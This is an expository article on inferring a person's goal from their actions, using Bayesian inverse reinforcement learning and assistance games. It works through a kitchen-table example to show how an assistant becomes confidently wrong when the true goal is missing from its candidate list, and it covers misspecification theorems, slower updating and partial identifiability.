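# Inferring a person's goal from their actions when the true goal is not among the candidates

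## How does an assistant infer a goal from actions?

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. For example, a passer-by who sees a woman with a pram stop at the foot of some steps infers that she wants to go up, and helps her carry it. Computer scientists have worked since at least the 1980s on getting machines to do the same, often so that the machine can help without waiting for instructions. A robot might pass a mechanic the tool he is about to need, or a desktop program might offer the folder that its user is clicking towards.

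The assistant is a robot or program that watches a person, called the principal, infers their goal and acts to advance it. It never observes the goal itself, only the principal's actions. The goals it can represent and give some probability to are its candidate set. Much of the research assumes that the principal's real goal is in this set. Readers need to understand that case before the one where the real goal is missing.

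### Goals, rewards and policies

Suppose a robot watches a person's hand cross a kitchen table, with a mug on the left and a plate on the right. At each step the hand moves left, forward or right. The robot's candidate set contains two goals, the mug and the plate.

A goal, in the simple sense used here, is a state of the world that the principal wants to bring about, such as having the mug in hand. A reward function is more general. It scores states and actions by how well they serve a goal. For example, it might give one point for holding the mug and nothing otherwise, or it might also subtract points for brushing against a hot kettle. Some authors use costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A policy gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each action.

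Given a reward function and a description of how actions change the world, a planner can compute the optimal policy, the one that collects the most reward over time. Along the way, it computes a value for each action in each state, usually written Q, which is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The states, actions, effects and rewards are together called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

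### Running the planner backwards

An assistant has the opposite problem, since it must infer the reward from the behaviour it sees. Stuart Russell set this problem out in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng gave algorithms for it under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a policy from rewards. IRL instead takes a record of someone's behaviour and a model of their surroundings, and finds the reward function that the behaviour optimises. The method assumes that the person collects as much reward as possible, acting as if no robot existed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this strong assumption "demonstration by expert".

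Even with that assumption, a person's behaviour doesn't determine a single reward function. A reward of zero everywhere fits any record of behaviour because it makes every policy optimal, and many less trivial functions usually fit too. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose one.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state world in which three reasonable kinds of reward function, each with its high reward in a different state, explain the same behaviour. Since the behaviour doesn't show which one is correct, they argue that the output should be a probability for each. Their method needs three inputs: an MDP without its rewards, a list of the states the expert was in and the actions taken there, and a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before the actions are taken into account. The likelihood is the probability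 of the observed actions if a particular reward function is the true one. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood to give the posterior, the probability of each reward function given those actions.

Ramachandran and Amir tested this on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two imperfect simulated experts, one that hadn't quite finished learning its task and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. Because the rewards came from a known random process over known states, the tests provide some evidence about how the method handles noisy behaviour but very little about how it handles goals nobody had thought of.

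Cognitive scientists reached the same mathematics while trying to explain how people understand each other's actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared this process to vision, which researchers often describe as graphics in reverse because it recovers a scene from an image. Inverse planning likewise works backward from an agent's path through an environment, combining it with a prior over goals to compute a posterior over goals. Baker and colleagues wanted to predict what a human observer would conclude, whereas IRL researchers usually want a reward function that a machine can use.

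### The Boltzmann model

The likelihood needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given goal chooses actions. Assuming that people always act optimally makes the inference far too sensitive to mistakes. If moving right is never optimal for someone who wants the mug, a single accidental move to the right rules out the mug for good.

The usual repair is the Boltzmann model, which takes its name and its form from statistical physics. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but every action keeps some probability:

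P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

Here s is the current state, g the goal and a the action. The denominator sums over every available action a′ so that the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on differences in value. An action whose value is d higher than another's is exp(β · d) times as likely.

In the kitchen table example, suppose a person who wants the mug moves left with probability 0.70, forward with 0.20 and right with 0.10, while a person who wants the plate moves left with probability 0.10, forward with 0.10 and right with 0.80. The probabilities for the mug come from a Boltzmann model with β set to 1, in which moving left is worth about 1.95 more than moving right, and moving forward is worth about 0.69 more than moving right. A real planner would recompute these values as the hand got closer to the mug, but keeping them fixed simplifies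 the arithmetic.

β sets how closely the person follows the assumed goal. At zero the values drop out and each move has probability one third, whatever the person wants. With β at 1 a mug-seeker is 7 times as likely to go left as right. Doubling β squares that ratio to 49, and the three probabilities become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Halving it instead gives 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As β grows without limit the person always takes the best action, and the brittle model returns. The number has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

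The parameter has several names. Baker and colleagues call it β and describe it as the level of determinism in a person's actions. Ramachandran and Amir call it α and describe it as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The first description is about the person, while the second is about the observer. Designers often pick a value without establishing whether any value describes real people well.

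### Bayes' rule over a finite list

With a behavioural model in hand, the inference is short. For a finite candidate set, Bayes' rule reads:

P(g | actions) = P(g) · P(actions | g) / Σ P(g′) · P(actions | g′)

The sum runs over every goal g′ in the candidate set. The likelihood P(actions | g) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the individual moves. An assistant can therefore update after each move by multiplying each goal's current probability by the probability of that move under that goal, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

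Suppose the person wants the mug and makes ten moves: 7 left, 2 forward and 1 right. Each move multiplies the odds between the goals by a fixed factor.

| Move | Probability if mug | Probability if plate | Factor in favour of mug | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 7 |
| Forward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1/8 | 1 |

Multiplying the factors gives 7⁷ × 2² × 1/8, or about 412,000. If the robot began with the two goals equally likely, the odds are now about 412,000 to 1 for the mug. The one move to the right divided the odds for the mug by 8, whereas a strictly optimal model would have ruled the mug out. The prior hardly matters by this stage, since even a robot that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the plate would end at about 412 to 1 for the mug.

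β matters a good deal more. If the robot used half the value of β for both goals, the same ten moves would give odds of about 400 to 1, and at double the value they would give more than a trillion to one. The evidence hasn't changed at all between those cases. The robot has only changed its view of how careful the person is.

The mug also explains the moves about 19 times better than purely random movement does. This exact sequence of ten moves has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 under the mug model, and 1 in 59,049 under random movement with each direction equally likely. Bayes' rule on the two candidates doesn't use this comparison, because it only compares the mug with the plate, and the rescaling step discards the rest. This does no harm here, because the winning candidate is also a good explanation.

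### Do people reason this way?

People infer goals from actions somewhat as a Bayesian model does, at least in mazes. In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a grid with a wall and three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. They were uncertain early in the path and became more certain as it went on, and the model's posterior probabilities changed in much the same way.

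When the wall was solid, a dot going round it could have been heading for A or B, and people gave the two goals similar probabilities. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, the same path led people to rate B as less likely early on, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. This judgement about a route the dot didn't take follows directly from the likelihood.

The study also compared several priors over goals. The simplest model allowed one fixed goal per path, so it could account for a detour only by lowering β, which means treating the dot's moves as more random. A richer model let the goal change partway through. It matched people's judgements best, with β at 2 and a 0.25 chance of a change after each move. A third model allowed for a subgoal on the way. The paper gives the example of a woman who suddenly turns and runs back down the street. She may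 be erratic, may have changed her mind, or may have just finished an errand such as posting a letter. An observer who can't represent errands can only conclude that she is erratic or has changed her mind.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended the approach to social goals in *Help or Hinder*. Twenty adults watched a large agent and a small one in a maze and judged whether the large one wanted to reach a flower, reach a tree, help the small one or hinder it. Predictions from inverse planning correlated with people's judgements at 0.83. A rival model that used only visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance, was only slightly lower overall at 0.77, though *Help or Hinder* reports a clearer gap on the social goals. Both studies used small groups and toy worlds, and both gave participants the list of possible goals. They are decent evidence that people weigh listed goals in roughly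 Bayesian fashion, but neither was designed to show how people come up with the list.

### From belief to help

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) formalized the problem of inferring a principal's goal and acting on that inference to help as the hidden-goal MDP. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed it into working assistants in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. The principal selects one goal from a finite set at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the principal does, but not the goal. The two take turns acting, and the assistant can normally choose to do nothing. Both receive the same reward, measured from the principal's perspective.

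Fern and colleagues proved that this problem is among the hardest in a class called PSPACE, even when every action has a predictable effect. Nobody has a fast general method for solving such problems exactly, so their assistants use a shortcut. After each of the principal's actions, they update the posterior by the multiply-and-rescale rule. They then work out the value of each action they could take under every candidate goal, average those values using the posterior as weights, and take the action with the highest average.

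In the table example, suppose that sliding the mug towards the hand saves the principal 5 seconds if they want the mug and delays them by 10 seconds if they want the plate. At even odds, sliding the mug loses 2.5 seconds on average, so the robot waits. A single move to the left raises the probability of the mug from 0.5 to 0.875. Sliding the mug now saves about 3 seconds on average, so the robot does it. With these stakes, the robot should act whenever the probability of the mug is above two thirds.

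*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same basic loop in a world of keys and locked doors. The assistant compares the cost of the other agent's observed actions with the cost of the best plan for each possible next step, and turns the differences into likelihoods with an exponential rule like Boltzmann's. In the worked example, two candidate goals start out equally likely, and the probability of the right one rises to about 0.8 after the agent takes a few steps towards a blue key. The assistant then fetches the key and opens the door itself, which cuts the agent's journey from 17 steps to 11.

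In a hidden-goal MDP, the principal follows a fixed policy, and the assistant infers the goal from the principal's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that this leaves out teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor instructor, and a sensible person would slow down, point out the spare beans and let the robot try. The researchers' alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (also called an assistance game), is a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive identical rewards. A parameter θ fixes the reward function. Only the human sees θ, though both know the prior from which it came. A hidden-goal MDP is the special case in which θ names a goal state and the human isn't trying to communicate.

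In one example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot started with every θ equally likely and assumes the human is an expert acting alone, it can conclude only that θ is between 0.5 and 1. Its average guess is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human had made one of each, worth 1, the robot would have concluded that θ was 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human therefore loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

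So a principal's best behaviour when an assistant is watching can differ from their best behaviour when acting alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games efficiently in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and also relaxed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In their solutions, the human teaches through their actions and the robot interprets those actions as teaching.

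In shared autonomy, the most hands-on arrangement, the principal controls a machine directly, and the machine combines those commands with actions of its own. For example, someone might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the arm's controller infers which object they are steering towards and adds some motion in that direction. Each push of the joystick is both a command and evidence about the goal. In the kitchen table example, the hand would be the robot's gripper and the ten moves would be ten pushes of the joystick.

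### The assumption underneath

All these methods distribute probability only among the candidate goals, and this restriction is usually explicit. Baker and colleagues assumed in their first experiment that the dot's goal was one of the three marked letters. Shen and colleagues define the problem so that the true goal belongs to the candidate set. In an assistance game, θ comes from the robot's existing set and prior, so the human can't want anything to which the robot assigns zero probability.

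Fern and colleagues came closest to considering what happens when the true goal is not on the list. In one of their experiments, a game with doors to open and things to collect, the system picked the player's goal and displayed it on the screen, so the goal was always on the list. They thought that an assistant without a description of its surroundings could usually learn one easily. They called doing without the list of goals "more problematic", because an assistant can observe states and actions but not goals, and it is unclear how it would learn the list from those observations. They suggested that a designer can often write down a list that is "perhaps not complete" but still useful. That may well be true of folders on a desktop, but the inference is sound only if the true goal is in the candidate set. The 412,000 to 1 odds for the mug, for example, hold only if the person at the table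 wanted either the mug or the plate.

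## What does the assistant believe when the true goal is not on its list?

Suppose the person at the kitchen table wants a kettle straight ahead of them, rather than the mug or the plate, and the robot's candidate set doesn't include the kettle. The kettle is a missing goal. The robot therefore has a misspecified model, meaning that none of its hypotheses describes how the person really chooses their moves. The person's hand makes ten moves: 8 forward, 1 left and 1 right.

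The robot uses the same factor for each kind of move as before, which gives 2⁸ × 7 × 1/8, or 224 to 1 in favor of the mug. If the two goals started out equally likely, the posterior for the mug is now about 0.996. That is far above the robot's two-thirds threshold for sliding the mug over, given the stakes used earlier.

The arithmetic is correct. The mug explains these moves 224 times better than the plate does, but it still explains them very badly. The table compares the two candidates with purely random movement and with a model of someone who wants the kettle, a model the robot doesn't have.

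| Model | Left | Forward | Right | Probability of these ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Plate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 in 1.25 billion |
| Random movement | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 in 59,049 |
| Kettle (not on the list) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 in 596 |

The robot ends up almost certain that the person wants the mug, whether or not the true goal is on its list. When the person wanted the mug, that goal explained their moves about 19 times better than random movement did. When the true goal is not on the list, random movement explains the moves more than 94 times better than the mug does. The sideways moves nearly cancel out, so almost all of the 224 comes from the eight forward moves. It therefore depends on the values of 0.20 and 0.10 that the two models happen to give a forward move, which is not the best action for either goal.

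### Relative and absolute fit

Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the listed goals to add up to one, so any probability the plate loses goes to the mug. The posterior therefore measures relative fit, or how well each candidate explains the actions compared with the others on the list. It carries no information about absolute fit, which is how well a candidate explains the actions at all.

The sum that Bayes' rule divides by does contain the information. With even priors, that sum is about 1 in 6,100 for the mug-seeker's ten moves and about 1 in 11 million for the kettle-seeker's, but the division removes this difference from the result. An assistant that kept the sum would still need something to compare it with, because any particular sequence of ten moves is improbable. Even the correct kettle model gives the kettle-seeker's moves a probability of only 1 in 596.

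Keeping a probability for every candidate goal, instead of a single best guess, doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains, for robot arms, that methods that track uncertainty account for which hypothesis might be correct, but not for whether any of them is.

*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) acknowledges that its definition "bakes into" the task the usual assumption that some listed goal explains the observations. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, try to prevent a different kind of overconfidence. When a pedestrian is halfway across a junction and the path so far fits two of four exits, their program keeps both exits probable until the path separates them. But they also assume that the observer knows the finite set of exits and that the pedestrian is heading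 for one of them. A program that makes these assumptions can rightly keep two exits probable and still have no way to represent someone walking to a bench in the middle of the junction.

### How fast the odds grow

The growth of the robot's confidence can be worked out exactly with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data that come from another:

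D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P is the true probability of each move a, and Q is its probability under the candidate. The logarithm measures how much more probable a move is under the truth than under the candidate, and the sum averages this over all moves, weighting each by its true probability. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

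Suppose the person chooses each move independently, with the probabilities in the kettle row of the table. The divergences of the two candidates from the truth are:

D(kettle ‖ mug) = 0.1 · log(0.1/0.7) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.2) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.914

D(kettle ‖ plate) = 0.1 · log(0.1/0.1) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.456

Each move adds log(Q_mug(a) / Q_plate(a)) to the logarithm of the odds for the mug. The average of that quantity over the person's real moves is

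Σ P(a) · log(Q_mug(a) / Q_plate(a)) = D(P ‖ Q_plate) − D(P ‖ Q_mug)

because the terms that involve only P cancel. The difference here is about 0.54 nats a move, so each move multiplies the odds by about 1.72 on average. Ten moves in these proportions give 224 to 1, twenty give about 50,000 to 1, and thirty give about 11 million to 1.

When the person wants the mug, the mug's divergence is zero and the odds grow by about 1.29 nats a move. A missing goal slows the robot down, but not by much. The robot becomes as sure of the mug after about 24 of the kettle-seeker's moves as it does after ten of the mug-seeker's. Because of the cancellation, the growth rate depends only on the gap between the two divergences. The robot would become confident just as quickly if both candidates were much further from the truth but the gap stayed the same. Random movement has a divergence of only 0.46 from the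 kettle-seeker's behaviour, about half the mug's, and this doesn't affect the odds either.

### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dealt with the general case, without the usual assumption that the model is correct. He proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

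*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) gives conditions under which belief settles on one candidate from a finite set. The observations must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, with only finitely many possible values. Every candidate must start with a positive probability and give a positive probability to every observation that can occur. If one candidate is then strictly closer to the truth than all the others, its posterior goes to 1 with certainty as the observations accumulate, however far from the truth it is. When the true goal is on the list, its divergence from the truth is zero, and the theorem gives the familiar result that the assistant learns the truth.

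The kettle example meets these conditions only because its moves are independent and their probabilities never change. At a real table, once the hand passed between the mug and the plate, a further move forward would be improbable under both goals, and the odds could grow at a different rate or even start to favour the plate. The rescaling would still divide all the probability between the two goals.

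The conditions also assume an observer who only watches. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses agents that learn from the results of their own actions, and for these agents the closest model depends on how they behave. An assistant becomes such an agent as soon as it starts to help. If the robot slides the mug into the path of the hand, the person has to move around it, and the robot then treats those detours as evidence about the goal. For a working assistant, Berk's theorem is therefore a good guide to what tends to happen, but not a guarantee. The theorem also describes only the long run, although at 0.54 nats a move, that takes only about ten moves to reach.

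### When two candidates are equally wrong

Berk also showed that two or more candidates can tie for closest, and that the posterior then need not settle. A tie occurs if we change the kitchen table slightly so that the plate model mirrors the mug model, with a plate-seeker moving left with probability 0.10, forward with 0.20 and right with 0.70. The kettle-seeker's behaviour is then equally far from both models.

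The sensible belief would be about 50% for each goal, since the moves contain no evidence for either. Forward moves now leave the odds unchanged, while each move left multiplies them by 7 and each move right divides them by 7. The kettle-seeker moves left and right equally often, so the logarithm of the odds takes a random walk, which tends to move far from its starting point. Three more moves to one side than to the other make the robot over 99% sure of one goal. After 100 moves, chance will have made it that sure of one goal or the other more than half the time.

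Yang and Zhu (2018) show the same effect with a coin in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. The coin is fair, but the only two candidate models give heads a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability of either model lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of datasets. After a million tosses, the figure is 0.9%, so Bayes' rule almost always strongly favours one of the two wrong models.

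Yang and Zhu then made one model slightly better by moving 0.4 to 0.42. The posterior eventually favors this model, but after 1,000 tosses the worse model still has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets, and that share stays above 1% until there are over 11,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The effect requires models that are wrong in opposite directions. When both models err towards tails, at 0.4 and 0.42, the posterior favors the better one without this overconfidence. A mug on the left and a plate on the right are wrong in opposite directions when the real goal is between them.

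The coin example simplifies a problem from Yang and Zhu's own field, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees from DNA. The first Bayesian calculation of this kind used 739 DNA sites from five species of great ape and gave its tree a probability of 0.9999. Most of the probabilities in later studies were 100%, so biologists began printing only the lower ones. Some of this certainty must be false, since different evolutionary models applied to the same data can each support a different tree. Yang and Zhu cautiously suggest that nearly equally wrong models are a major cause. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports the same pattern in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model can receive almost all the probability even though other measures of fit show little difference between the models. None of these studies is about inferring goals, but they show that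 the problem affects real data as well as simplified examples.

### When the goal is a number

Some assistants infer a number, such as the relative worth of paperclips and staples to the human in the earlier example, rather than choosing from a short list. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's result to very large continuous families of candidates. The posterior again gathers around the closest candidate, provided that the prior puts enough probability near it and the family isn't too complex.

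An assistant that infers a number can also report a credible interval, a range that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. A designer could use its width as a safety check and let the assistant act only when the interval is narrow. This works well if the model is correct and there is enough data, because about 95% of the 95% intervals would then contain the true value over many repetitions.

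Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this guarantee fails when the model is wrong. The intervals gather around the closest candidate, but they can have the wrong width. In their example, an observer estimates an average and assumes that the readings have a standard deviation of 1. The interval's width depends only on that assumption and the number of readings, not on how scattered the readings are. If the true standard deviation is 3, a 95% interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time, and more data don't help. That percentage falls towards zero as the scatter grows and rises towards 100% as it shrinks.

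In that example, the closest candidate at least has the correct average. When the true goal is missing, the family may contain no correct value. An interval of the right width would then correctly express the uncertainty about the closest listed preference, which the principal may not hold.

### Updating more slowly

In the examples so far, Bayes' rule has moved towards the closest candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014; journal version 2017) found cases where it doesn't, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They fitted curves to data in which half the points were noisy readings around a flat line at zero and the other half sat exactly at the origin. The candidates were curves of increasing complexity, all of which assumed equal noise everywhere. The flat line was among them, and it was both the closest in KL divergence and the best at prediction. Bayesian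 updating nevertheless favoured complicated curves that bent to fit the noise. In a related experiment, the average squared error of the Bayesian predictions was about three times that of the best candidate until there were about 100 data points.

The theorems above don't rule this out, because their conditions fail here. A weighted mixture of several bad curves can assign the data a higher probability than the single best curve, and Bayes' rule then favors the mixture. In this case, the mixture assigned a very high probability to the points at the origin, which made up for its poor predictions elsewhere.

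Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make each observation count for less. They raise the likelihood to a power η (eta), called the learning rate:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) · P(actions | g)^η

Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary rule, and setting it to 0 keeps the belief from ever changing. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well candidates drawn from the posterior would have predicted each new data point. On the curve-fitting data, it chose about 0.4 and then predicted very well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did almost as well as the ordinary rule.

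With a learning rate of 0.4, the robot at the kitchen table would be less confident after ten moves, with odds of about 8.7 to 1 and a posterior of 0.90. But 25 moves in the same proportions would bring the odds back to 224 to 1. Bervoets and colleagues show that when a finite candidate set has one closest member, a reduced learning rate leads to the same certainty as Bayes' rule, only later.

They prefer a different cautious rule, in which the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the Bayesian update, and the weight on the update shrinks as observations accumulate. Under this rule, the belief settles on whichever mixture of the candidates predicts best, so it need not go to 1. This can be a great improvement. With the fair coin, an even mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 is exactly right. At the kitchen table the gain is small, because no mixture of the mug and the plate assigns a probability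 above 0.20 to forward moves. With the original plate model, the robot would settle at about 0.94 for the mug.

Slower updating is useful when the list contains a good candidate that ordinary updating might miss. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that a smaller learning rate does not make the model less wrong, and they claim only that it gives the best result the model allows.

### Close in prediction, far apart in value

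KL divergence ranks candidates by how well they predict the person's actions, but the candidate that predicts best may not lead the assistant to do something useful. Suppose the person wants the hot kettle and plans to set it on the plate. Sliding the plate closer would help them, while sliding the mug closer would put it in their way. The ten moves are the same as before, so the odds are still 224 to 1 for the mug.

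Two goals can lead to the same actions but call for different help. One person reaches for a mug because they want coffee, and another because it is too near the edge of the table. A robot can't tell these goals apart by watching the reach, but filling the mug helps only the person who wants coffee.

Sometimes the closest candidate is a good substitute. Someone who wants the teaspoon standing in the mug moves much like someone who wants the mug, and will be glad if the assistant slides the mug towards them. Similarly, Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 results include a case in which the observer wrongly assumes that errors follow a bell curve and still recovers the right relationship between two quantities. Grünwald and van Ommen call a task "KL-associated" if the candidate closest in KL divergence is also the best one for the task. For the curves they studied, minimizing squared prediction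 error is such a task. For other tasks, they advise redesigning the model or altering it to suit the task, since a smaller learning rate isn't enough. Helping a person isn't KL-associated in general, because how bad a mistake is depends on what the person values, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

### A prior of zero

More evidence usually corrects a bad prior. Suppose the robot had given the kettle one chance in a million and split the rest evenly between the mug and the plate. After the ten moves, it would still favor the mug over the kettle by about 53 to 1. After twenty moves in the same proportions, it would favor the kettle over the mug by about 175 to 1.

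Leaving the kettle off the list is the same as giving it a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Even if the person repeatedly picks up the kettle and pours from it, its probability stays at zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart note that, for models of any size, if the prior puts all its probability on a set of candidates that excludes the truth, so does every posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen quote the statistician A. P. Dawid, who wrote in 1982 that when an event with a prior probability of zero happens anyway, the distribution must be "modified or replaced". Bayes' rule can do neither, so a designer or some other part of the assistant has to make the change.

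## Why not put every possible goal on the list?

Adding the kettle to the candidate set lets the robot infer the right goal in this example. With the kettle model from the earlier table, the odds after the ten moves are about 9,360 to 1 for the kettle over the mug. If the three goals started out equally likely, the robot assigns the kettle a probability of more than 99.9%.

Adding more goals to the list can fix a missing goal, but it isn't clear where to stop. Suppose the designer also includes the goal "make exactly these ten moves, in this order". That goal predicts the moves with certainty, so before priors are taken into account, it is favored over the kettle goal by about 600 to 1. But it is useless to an assistant, because if it were true, the person would already have finished and the robot would have nothing to help with.

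A suitable prior can keep this particular goal from winning. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of ten moves, and a designer who doesn't know the moves in advance would have to list a goal for each. If those goals together get the same prior probability as the kettle, the kettle beats the exact sequence by about 99 to 1. If each of them gets as much as the kettle, the exact sequence wins by about 600 to 1. With only the mug and the plate on the list, ten moves were enough to outweigh almost any prior, but on a list this wide the same ten moves can favor either goal, depending on the prior.

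### Many reward functions, one behaviour

Sensible candidates can also be impossible to tell apart, a problem researchers call partial identifiability. Even unlimited observation only narrows the reward function down to a family of possible functions. If the observer assumes strict optimality, that family always includes the zero reward. Under the Boltzmann model, a person with nothing to gain would act at random, so this model usually rules out the zero reward, but other ambiguities remain.

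In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that, for known surroundings and a fixed β, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution or a combination of the two.

Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

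γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the spot beside the mug has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of zero. The person gets 9 extra points on reaching the spot and loses 10 on leaving it. If they leave one step later, discounting shrinks the loss to 9, which cancels the gain. If they stay, they lose 1 point at every later step, and those losses also total 9 after discounting. The extra rewards never change which action is better, so an observer can't tell someone who is indifferent to the spot from someone who likes arriving there and dislikes leaving.

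S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose that grabbing a full mug spills it half the time. A reward of 10 for a clean grab and 0 for a spill averages 5, and so does the reverse, so the person grabs the mug equally often in both cases. Rewards for outcomes that never happen can take any value.

This ambiguity does no harm if the assistant uses the reward in the same environment it was learned in. Skalse and Abate showed that, in that case, all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann policy rank every policy in the same order. More ambiguity remains if the person always acts optimally. An observer who sees every optimal action can recover the best policies, but usually not the ranking of the others. If the person always picks the same one of several equally good actions, the observer may not recover even the full set of best policies.

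Rewards that fit the same behaviour can rank policies differently once the effects of actions or the discount factor change. If the person switches to a mug with a lid that never spills, the two rewards for grabbing it, which used to agree, differ by 10 points. If the assistant plans with a discount factor γ of 0.5, visiting the spot beside the mug for one step is worth 4 extra points instead of none. Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. They proved that if the effects of actions change even in one state, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true in almost any environment if the discount factor changes.

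These worst-case results prove that such pairs exist, but they don't show that a sensible prior would give them much weight. Still, an assistant often faces changed conditions. For example, a robot arm can reach and lift things that its principal can't.

Watching the person in several environments helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, the inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer to new ones, even if the exact reward stays unknown. Another common step is to add a constraint that selects one member of the family, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. The answer is then unique, but it is the true reward only if the constraint holds for that person.

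### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the behavioural model has been fixed. The ambiguity becomes much worse if the list also has to cover the different ways people fall short of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't determine what a person wants in this case, even with a preference for simple explanations.

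Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner and a reward function. The planner turns the reward function into actions, including every bias and mistake. A pair is compatible with the person if the planner, given that reward function, produces the person's policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the entire policy and how the world works, so further observation would add no information.

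Observing a policy can't rule out any reward function on its own, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces that policy without using the reward. Regret is the value lost by acting on the inferred goal instead of the true one. An assistant that picks one reward function and acts on it can't rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible.

Scientists usually break such ties with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They describe three degenerate pairs, shown here beside the intended one for the person who wants the kettle.

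| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly good, with slips | Points for having the kettle | They want the kettle (intended) |
| Fully rational | One point for each action they actually take | They want to move exactly as they do |
| Fully anti-rational | Minus one point for each of those actions | They hate every move and always choose the worst |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | They want nothing and move this way regardless |

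The fully rational pair generalizes "make exactly these ten moves." Given the policy, a short program can build any of the three degenerate pairs, for example by attaching a reward of zero to a planner that always outputs the policy. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore all close to the minimum complexity. The proof makes the mild assumption that the programming language can express these basic operations briefly.

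A goal and its opposite can also explain the same behaviour equally well. If we reverse the sign of the reward in any compatible pair, and reverse the planner so that it pursues what it used to avoid, the behaviour is identical and the complexity is about the same. Someone who wants the kettle and is fairly good at getting it acts just like someone who dreads the kettle and is fairly bad at avoiding it. If an assistant gave the two possibilities equal weight, every action's benefit under one would cancel its harm under the other, so the assistant would have no reason to choose one action over another.

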